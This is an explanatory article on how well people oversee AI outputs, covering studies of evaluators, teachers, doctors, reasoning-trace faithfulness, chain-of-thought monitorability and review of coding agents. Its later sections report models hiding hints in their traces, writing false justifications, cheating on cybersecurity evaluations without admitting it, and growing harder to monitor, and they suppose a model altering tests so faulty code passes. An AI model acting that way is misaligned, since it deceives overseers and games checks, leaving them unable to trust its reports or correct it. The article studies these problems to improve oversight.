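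The scoring form asked separately about correctness, depth, bias and other qualities, but this did not make the evaluators read more closely. They often confused these qualities, for instance by commenting on an answer's depth when the question was about its correctness, so a high score for correctness may have meant only that the answer seemed thorough. Oliveira and colleagues think the evaluators skimmed for familiar terms and then scored their overall impression.

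These habits make more sense with human authors. Someone who writes a memo with twenty references has usually had to do some reading, so the references are evidence of effort and perhaps of knowledge. A language model can easily produce the same format whether or not the content is right. The model's answer about the flat was based on real cases, so a lawyer who judged it by its citations would have been reassured. To see the problem, she would have had to notice that it didn't mention the 2018 amendment.

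All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and the study did not vary an answer's length while keeping its content the same. It gives detailed examples of how people misread answers, but it can't establish how often they do so or how much of the effect comes from length. Oliveira and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Steyvers and others, which found that longer answers increased people's trust even when they were less accurate.

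### Noticing something doubtful

People may not object to an error even when they can see the evidence of it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Four answers were correct in the harsh version, making the fair grade 8, and one was correct in the lenient version, making the fair grade 2. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the rest that an AI had. Each teacher then gave the work their own grade.

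When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave grades 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points when the grade was labelled as a colleague's and 1.8 when it was labelled as an AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

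*AI blind spot* (2026), Monash Business School's press article about the study, says the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction". But the 22% figure measures how far the teachers' grades were from the fair grade, not how many fewer teachers made a correction.

The label was also a fairly small part of the problem. The proposed grade was three points off, and any teacher could have worked out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. Yet even when the harsh grade was labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' grades were still off by almost half that much. One explanation is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Some teachers may also have had their own reasons for giving a grade other than the fair one. No group graded the same work without seeing a proposed grade, so it is unclear how much of the gap the proposal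 caused.

The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who might seem best prepared to question an AI. In the harsh version, the label widened the gap by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate and 0.49 among those who rated their technological skills highly. The largest effect, 0.53 points, was among humanities teachers. The effect was small enough to be due to chance among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, those without a postgraduate degree and those less confident with technology.

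In the Monash article, Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning". But a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another don't prove that the groups differ. The ranges of plausible values overlapped for some comparisons, including the one by age, and the paper recommends caution.

It is also uncertain why teachers were more willing to accept harsh grades from an AI. Megalokonomou says, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." In support, the paper attributes about 73% of the label's effect to how capable teachers thought the grader was. But teachers rated the AI as less capable than the human colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading the work, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the grade they had just given.

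Warnings can make people somewhat more alert. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. But people who know that an AI makes mistakes can still fail to recognise a particular mistake. Participants who accepted more of the AI's biased advice, and so made more errors themselves, tended to find its suggestions more helpful.

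### Checking the doubt

To settle a doubt about an AI's answer, a person has to compare the answer with other evidence and interpret that evidence correctly. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments in which doctors failed to do this after an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. The doctors judged the treatment to be only moderately effective for patients in the low-sensitivity group, despite seeing evidence to the contrary.

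In a second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it. According to the lead author, the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, the doctors made the same mistake. They were no better at recognising the AI's errors than the lay people in an earlier study.

A single recovery doesn't show that a treatment works, because the patient might have recovered anyway. A doctor has to compare how often patients recover with and without the treatment, separately for each group the AI has sorted them into. Someone who takes the AI's classification for granted may instead see each recovery or failure as what they would expect from that kind of patient. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, can similarly mislead people who research an answer online.

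People can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists relied on the predictions less than they should have, so deference can't explain this result. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as if they were statistically independent.

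An invented example shows why that is a mistake. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and radiologists find a scan suspicious six times as often in patients who have the disease as in those who don't. Before the scan, the odds of disease are 1 to 9. If a radiologist finds the scan suspicious, the odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

An AI then flags the same scan, and its flags are also six times as common among patients with the disease. If the flag were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 36 to 9, or 80%. But if the AI reacts to the same shadow as the radiologist and flags exactly the scans that the radiologist finds suspicious, its flag adds no information and the probability is still 40%. A radiologist who took the AI's agreement as a second opinion would then be far too confident. The specialist in property law was in the same position when her colleague had learned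 from the same law reports.

### Acting on the doubt

The experts who scored teaching videos for Dong and colleagues often doubted the AI judge's scores when those scores were wrong. They rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for sound scores.

This study's catch rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10% are based on counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a rejection. Counting a 3 as well would probably raise both rates and could not lower them. To avoid choosing a cut-off, researchers plot the catch rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve (AUC) measures how well the ratings separate wrong scores from sound ones. It is the same measure as the AUROC that Xu and colleagues used for GPT-5-mini's confidence.

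Here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen sound score, with ties counting as half. Suppose an expert gives three planted errors ratings of 1, 3 and 4, and three sound scores ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Of the nine possible pairs, the planted error has the lower rating in six, the same rating in two and the higher rating in one. The AUC is (6 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or about 0.78.

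The experts' actual AUC was almost the same, at 0.77. But when they could revise their own scores, they changed 21% of the 312 ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the 960 where it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings.

The experts were revising scores they had given before they saw the AI's, so leaving a score unchanged could be the right response to a planted error. An expert who had given a video a 4 and then saw a planted score of 1, for example, should have kept the 4. Only 17% of the revisions made in response to planted errors moved towards the planted score and away from the reference answer. That is about 11 of the 312 ratings, so the planted errors misled few experts.

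Most of the experts' doubts about the AI's answers appeared in their agreement ratings but not in which scores they changed. Dong and colleagues suggest using such disagreement to decide which videos need another review.

In many jobs, the AI's answer takes effect unless the person reviewing it changes it. A lawyer who doubts a model's draft but sends it anyway lets any errors through, even if she would have given the draft a low rating.

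### Making people answer first

To keep an AI's answer from displacing a judge's own view, designers can make the judge commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think actively instead of just accepting a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded in *To trust or to think* (2021) that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Less overreliance does not necessarily make people more accurate, because someone who ignored the AI completely would avoid overreliance but also lose the benefit of its correct answers.

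In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy of having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. The participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% on the next three sets of ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

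The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, so the participants rejected more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two options, so anyone who rejected its answer was right. Their 58% accuracy was therefore also the share of the AI's errors they caught.

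In the last block, participants who had answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen it first. Each group had only 24 people, and individuals differed widely, so the standard error of that 13-point gap is roughly 7 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that answering first does harm, and no evidence that it helps.

Participants' first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, but their final answers did. The participants had often formed a correct view and then abandoned it when the AI disagreed. They also became less confident in their first answers, although these were not significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants may have questioned their own judgement instead of the AI because they had heard that it was 96% accurate.

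Given that figure, changing their answers was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time and their errors are independent. The AI is then right and the doctor wrong in 24% of cases (0.96 × 0.25), and the reverse is true in 3% (0.04 × 0.75). When they disagree, the AI is therefore right eight times out of nine. The doctors' mistake was to keep deferring to the AI after it had stopped being reliable.

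This may also explain why Dong and colleagues' experts, who likewise scored the videos first, were rarely misled. The researchers had told them that the assistant could be wrong, and had planted only errors that the experts could check against the video. Answering first may protect a judge's view only if the judge has some reason to trust that view over the AI's. The two studies are very different, though, and neither tested this explanation directly.

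The participants in the heart-sound trial had a clue that the AI was failing, because it disagreed with them more and more often. With the invented figures above, the doctor and the AI would disagree on 27% of recordings while the AI was 96% accurate, on 50% once its accuracy fell to half, and on 75% when it was always wrong. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and their accompanying images, which should have made participants more suspicious. Yet after the experiment, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed in any way, the number rose to 18.

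A computer could easily count those disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. If doctors recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, a hospital could track how often the two differed and investigate when the rate rose. The trial did not test this method, but the method would not rely on any individual doctor noticing the change or standing by their own answer.

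## Whether people can follow a model's reasoning by reading it

A judge who sees only an answer has to work out alone where it might be wrong. If the model also wrote a reasoning trace, the judge can look for the mistake in its steps. Suppose that, before advising the buyer of the flat, the model wrote this:

1. The Specific Relief Act governs the buyer's claim.
2. Under the Act, a court may refuse specific performance at its discretion.
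3. The buyer paid one instalment late.
4. A court will probably refuse, so the buyer should settle for damages.

The trace is sound if its steps are true and support the conclusion. This one is unsound because step 2 ignores the 2018 amendment. The trace is faithful if its steps actually produced the advice. But the lawyer might have mentioned in her question that her client was tired of the dispute, and the model might have recommended a settlement for that reason without writing it down. The lawyer understands how the model used the trace if she can tell which steps affected later ones. She may expect that correcting step 2 would change the advice, even though the late payment in step 3 would have led the model to the same conclusion.

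A trace can have one of these properties without the others. If a model recalls the answer to a textbook problem and then writes out the standard proof, the trace is sound but unfaithful. If it relies on a false premise and writes that premise down, the trace is faithful but unsound. The lawyer can check soundness from her knowledge of the law, but she can't establish faithfulness by reading alone, because the text may omit the real cause of the answer.

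### Finding the faulty step

The layout of a trace affects how well people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats. They kept 27 problems that it solved correctly in all six, and planted one error in copies of nine of them, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the problem. Each of 50 participants saw one of these nine problems in every format, with errors in some versions but not others, and had to pick the step containing the error or answer that there was none.

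| Format | Preferred overall | Located the planted error | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The majority result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Answer without worked steps | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

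Participants liked the plan format best, but they located little more than half of the planted errors with it. With plain steps, they located nearly all of the errors and raised the fewest false alarms. Participants most often named the subproblem format as best for locating errors, and they did locate errors well with it, but they also reported errors in a fifth of the correct traces.

If locating an error counts as catching it, the break-even condition implies that someone reading plain steps would reduce errors for any model that is wrong more than about 7.5% of the time. For someone reading a plan and its execution, the threshold would be about 25%.

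The figures are rough. Each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, so the gap between the lowest and highest false alarm rates amounts to about six judgements at most. The formats differed more in how well participants located errors, but the researchers planted errors in factual questions for only two of the formats, so the mix of problems differed too. The traces were also only about four steps long, and people may miss errors in a trace of several hundred steps that they would find in a short one.

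Judges can also agree that a model failed but disagree about why. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had twelve models solve mathematical word problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether each answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had noticed an important detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers made the same two decisions about 179 of the solutions.

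The native speakers and the AI judge agreed 97.8% of the time about whether the answer was correct. They agreed on the reason for failure in 50.7% of 142 solutions, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was about 0.09 for the reasons and 0.93 for the answers.

People seem able to judge with some consistency why a model failed. When a second group of native speakers judged the same solutions, their kappa with the first group was 0.66 on the 121 where both gave a definite verdict. The AI judge was the outlier, mostly because of its instructions. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions people had received, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. However, both groups had read the same worked example, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the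 same narrow definition.

Some of the disagreement came from translation errors in two test questions, which asked what share of some puppies had spots. The Bengali and Chinese versions left out a phrase saying that one owner's puppies were spotted, so the translated text supported an answer of 11%, but the reference answer was still 89%. In 27 of the 32 affected solutions, the AI judge recorded that the model had noticed a detail and dropped it. One group of people recorded this in only 4 solutions, and the other in only 8.

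### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A reference answer can also lead a judge to accept bad reasoning because its conclusion is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the solutions, and AI models independently did the same for all of them. The lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, but 24 of those, about one in six, contained a false step.

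These errors were harmless in 22 of the 24 solutions, because the model corrected the mistake later or the mistake concerned a side remark or a calculation that did not affect the answer. The other two solutions reached the right answer by luck. In one of them, the question asked in part whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model reasoned that an amplitude would fall, which is a different quantity, and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass.

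Eight AI judges then looked for errors in all the solutions. Without the correct answer, they flagged 62% of the flawed solutions and 35% of the sound ones. With it, they flagged 84% of the flawed solutions and 24% of the sound ones. All of the improvement in detecting flawed solutions came from those with wrong answers, where the detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, the rate fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

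The judges could improve in this way simply by comparing each solution's final answer with the reference answer. To test this, the researchers showed seven of them the solutions with wrong answers again and told them that the wrong answers were correct. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no reference answer. Without a reference answer, the judges had pinpointed the first error in 177 cases. In 98 of those cases, the same judge accepted the solution when given the false answer.

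The reverse happened when the researchers supplied a false reference answer for a sound solution. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new flags, the judges blamed a step in the middle of the argument rather than the conclusion.

The same thing can happen without anyone planting a false answer. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. They did not test whether people rely on reference answers in the same way, but a supervisor who is sure that specific performance is discretionary might, for example, read the trace about the flat less critically than one who is unsure.

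Even without a misleading reference answer, people found it hard to agree on where a solution went wrong. In a pilot study, six annotators read 18 of the physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. That last figure rose to 64% when neighbouring steps counted as a match. The participants in Lim and colleagues' study did far better with plain steps, but they were looking for errors the researchers had made easy to locate.

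There is no dispute about what counts as an error if a computer can check every step. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, on these problems and their correct solutions. On problems no harder than those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning traces, but on the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid ones. In more than half of the invalid traces, the arithmetic was correct and the only mistake was combining the wrong quantities, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted them.

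The researchers also trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems. At the difficulty seen in training, these models still answered 82% of problems correctly but never produced a valid trace, so they must have worked out those answers without the argument they wrote down. Most of their success was on short problems, however. On the longest problems at the trained difficulty, they were right 20% of the time, compared with about 15% for always answering zero.

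### What a trace leaves out

A trace may omit what determined the answer even if every step in it is true. Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model's plausible explanation can leave out factors that influenced its answer. Puduppully and colleagues cite this finding as one reason for caution in reading traces.

Researchers can test for such omissions by giving a model a question with a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they can check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic ran such a test in April 2025 on two models trained to write long traces, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Someone relying on the traces to find out whether a model had used a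 hint would therefore have missed most of the cases.

In a further experiment, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for their choices instead of mentioning the hints. Both models in the April 2025 test are now old, but the problem persists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that they often did not reason about their rule-breaking in their traces, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

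However, a model that doesn't mention a hint hasn't necessarily given a false account of its reasoning. In work that Exame also describes, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the steps a model writes without appearing in them. For example, a remark that the client is tired of the dispute might lead a model to look for arguments for settling, and those arguments might then actually produce its advice. For some models, more than half of the traces that the hint test classed as unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures.

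The share of traces that count as faithful therefore depends on what a researcher requires them to contain. The lawyer would still want to know about the omission. If her passing remark swayed the advice, she could ask again without it, but the arguments in the trace give her no reason to.

### Which steps affected the later ones

Readers may also misunderstand how a model used the steps it did write down. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this by deleting one sentence from a trace and having the model regenerate a later one.

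Let *q* be the question, *S* the sentences the model has written so far, and M(*q*, *S*) the sentence it writes next, called the target. The target depends on an earlier sentence *C* if

M(*q*, *S*) ≉ M(*q*, *S* without *C*)

where ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers always had the model choose the most probable next word, so any change had to come from the deletion. They did not test the sentence immediately before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence may simply write it again.

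An AI judge then rated how similar the old and new targets were, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the ratings in between.

One of the problems asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of these four earlier sentences it depended on:

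- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence that repeats the figures from the problem and ends "each sprint is 60 m."
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the length of a sprint. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find", and participants saw this new beginning as a hint.

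The researchers made 50 such questions from the traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 simple arithmetic problems. The 80 participants all had university degrees and could earn a bonus for doing well. They chose correctly 29% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 25%, and the best of them scored 48%. Participants did no better if they had a scientific background, already knew about reasoning traces, or spent longer on a question.

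Readers were also often wrong when they agreed. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct on 10 of them (40%). The abstract says 42%, which is not possible with 25 questions.

Participants averaged 29% across the two models, but they scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Qwen-3's traces may have led readers towards the wrong sentences. But there were only about 25 questions for each model, and the statistical tests did not account for some questions being harder than others, so the gap might be different with another set of questions.

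The sprint example also shows two limits of the method. The length of a sprint appears in both the problem and sentence B, so the model can still find it without B. When two passages contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, and the test will then show no dependence on either. A reader who chose B would have been wrong about the effect of deleting it, but right that it contains the information in the target.

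Deleting C also changed only the model's next sentence, and the model may well have still reached the same total of 540 metres. An overseer usually wants to know what the conclusion depends on, and people might be better at judging that than at predicting the next sentence. Levy and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of problem, but they tested only simple arithmetic.

Their results are still a good reason not to assume that the most convincing line in a trace is the source of the answer. In the advice about the flat, a lawyer would probably blame step 2. To check this, someone would have to correct that step, have the model continue from there and see whether it still recommended settling.

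### Reading a trace for intentions

An overseer may not need to know how every sentence in a model's reasoning depends on the others. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning can reveal an intent to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. If a model writes that it will alter a test so that its faulty code passes, a reader can stop it without knowing which earlier sentence led to the plan.

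On this view, what matters is the system's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A trace could misdescribe most of a calculation and still reveal a harmful plan, and a completely faithful trace could be so long or technical that a reader missed the plan. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats two links as separate, each with its own limits: the link from the model's computation to the trace, and the link from the trace to its reader.

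Finding an intention in a trace is much stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose a model uses a hint in 100 of 1,000 answers, mentions it in 25 of those traces, and never mentions a hint it did not use. A trace that mentions a hint then shows that the model used it. Of the 975 traces that mention no hint, 75 still come from answers that used one, so reading such a trace lowers the probability that the model used a hint only from 10% to 7.7%. If the model mentioned the hint in 95 of the 100 traces, the probability would fall to about 0.6%.

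The case for reading traces is strongest when a model cannot do a task without writing steps down. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it may have to write down intermediate results and use them to carry out a long calculation or plan. A model can use a one-word hint without writing such steps, so Anthropic's results may be weak evidence about how visible a complicated plan would be. The models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on unrelated traces fit this argument, because they managed short problems without a useful trace but did little better on long ones than if they had always answered zero.

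However, a model can need its reasoning trace to complete a task even when the trace tells a reader little. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures even on tasks that required written reasoning, so the failures cannot all be cases of a model justifying an answer it had already reached. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour, in models with at most 31 billion parameters.

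Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces with about 10% of the text scrambled. On the hardest problems, none of these models' traces passed the program's check, yet 60% of their answers were right, about the same share as for models trained on intact traces. This shows that a trace can be useful to a model without being a valid argument. These models were trained to write scrambled text, though, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training produces such traces.

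Reading traces has had mixed results. Exame describes a simulated security test by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full trace. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the result. AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other tests that Exame mentions, reading the trace exposed problems that were not visible from the actions alone.

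Traces are also becoming less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The more detailed system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

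AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was an estimated six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Models therefore need written steps for fewer tasks than before, although they may still need them for work that takes people days.

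OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they become more capable. The paper examines how much models can do without a trace and how well they can control what they write in one, though it calls these imperfect proxies for monitorability.

The design of the models could speed up the loss of readable reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard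 for keeping reasoning traces monitorable.

Readers could misjudge how sentences depend on each other, as Levy and colleagues claim, and still detect intentions, as Korbak and colleagues claim. To test whether traces help overseers, researchers could use tasks that a model fails when it cannot write its steps down. Some judges would see only the model's actions, and others would also see its trace. The researchers would know which runs contained misbehaviour, so they could compare the two groups' catch rates and false alarm rates. If the trace raised the catch rate without adding many false alarms, it would be useful for oversight even if the same judges scored 29% on Levy and colleagues' test. If it made no difference, or made judges more likely to accept bad actions, the case for relying on traces would be much weaker.

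The researchers could also apply Levy and colleagues' method to the sentences that judges take as evidence of a plan. They would delete or reverse such a sentence, along with any other passage stating the same plan, and see whether the model still carried out the plan. If it did, the judges would have caught the misbehaviour but misunderstood what led to it, and correcting the sentence would not have prevented the misbehaviour.

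## Reviewing AI agents at the speed they work

A lawyer who asks a model for advice has one answer to check, perhaps with a few steps of reasoning. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions. If she gives an agent the whole claim over the flat, it might search the client's files, read case reports, draft a letter to the seller and send emails. She may then have hundreds of things to check, and the agent can take several more actions while she is still reading about the first.

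A reviewer can catch some errors only by reading several actions together. Suppose the agent copies the client's whole file into a new folder to work on it. Forty actions later, it gives the seller's lawyer access to that folder to exchange a draft. Each action looks sensible alone, but together they reveal the client's private notes to the other side.

Other actions can't be undone. If the agent mistakenly emails the seller an offer to settle for damages, the buyer gains little when the lawyer notices that evening. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency stops and rollbacks (restoring an earlier state) might not work for agents. For irreversible actions, the catch rate should count only the errors a judge finds before the agent acts.

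### What partial review catches

Suppose a judge reads a share *s* of an agent's actions and catches a share *c* of the errors in them. If errors are equally common in the actions she doesn't read, she catches a share *s*·*c* of all errors. For example, if the agent makes 50 errors and she reads 20% of its actions, about 10 of the errors are in the part she reads. If she catches 40% of those, she finds about 4, or 8% of the total.

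She catches an even smaller share of errors like the shared folder, which span two actions. If she picks actions at random, the chance that she reads both is 0.2², or 4%. With the same catch rate, she finds 1.6% of such errors. Reading actions in unbroken runs helps if the two are close together, but not if forty other actions separate them.

The share she reads also depends on the agent's speed. If she can read *m* actions an hour and the agent takes *n*, then *s* is at most *m*/*n*, so doubling the agent's speed halves the share of errors she catches. She could read faster, but would probably miss more errors. Choosing which actions to read would work better. If she could pick out the 20% of actions that contain 70% of the errors, she would catch 28% of all errors.

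### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main version of a program. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

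The total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

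Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with written comments | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without comments | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The middle row is ambiguous because a reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully.

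The reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient towards AI-authored code as such. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with traces of AI got a human review less often than others, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The review rate was lowest, at under 30%, for people running fleets of agents. Volume seems to be a large part of the problem, although these people's review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI use.

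Human review was even rarer in a large dataset of AI-generated pull requests on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most of these pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. Many open-source projects have no staff whose job is to review, so these findings don't carry over to companies.

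Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If thinner review had let through many serious defects that reviewers used to catch, reverts should have become more common.

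But a revert happens only if someone notices the defect and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Slow-acting problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify, may not lead to a revert for years. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times compared with 1.8), and the data don't show whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones. The flat revert rate could mean that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or that human review never caught much of what leads to reverts. Planting known defects and counting how many each kind of review finds would help distinguish between these explanations.

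### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Neither rate shows how carefully users review. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect judge would still approve 99%, and people often reject a plan simply because they want something else.

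To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click.

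Auto mode, an automated check that blocks commands it classifies as risky, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, so they were a poor external guide to the automated check.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report a false alarm rate for the experiment, and a check that blocked nearly everything would have scored just as well. Auto mode doesn't seem to do that in practice, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, had a command blocked.

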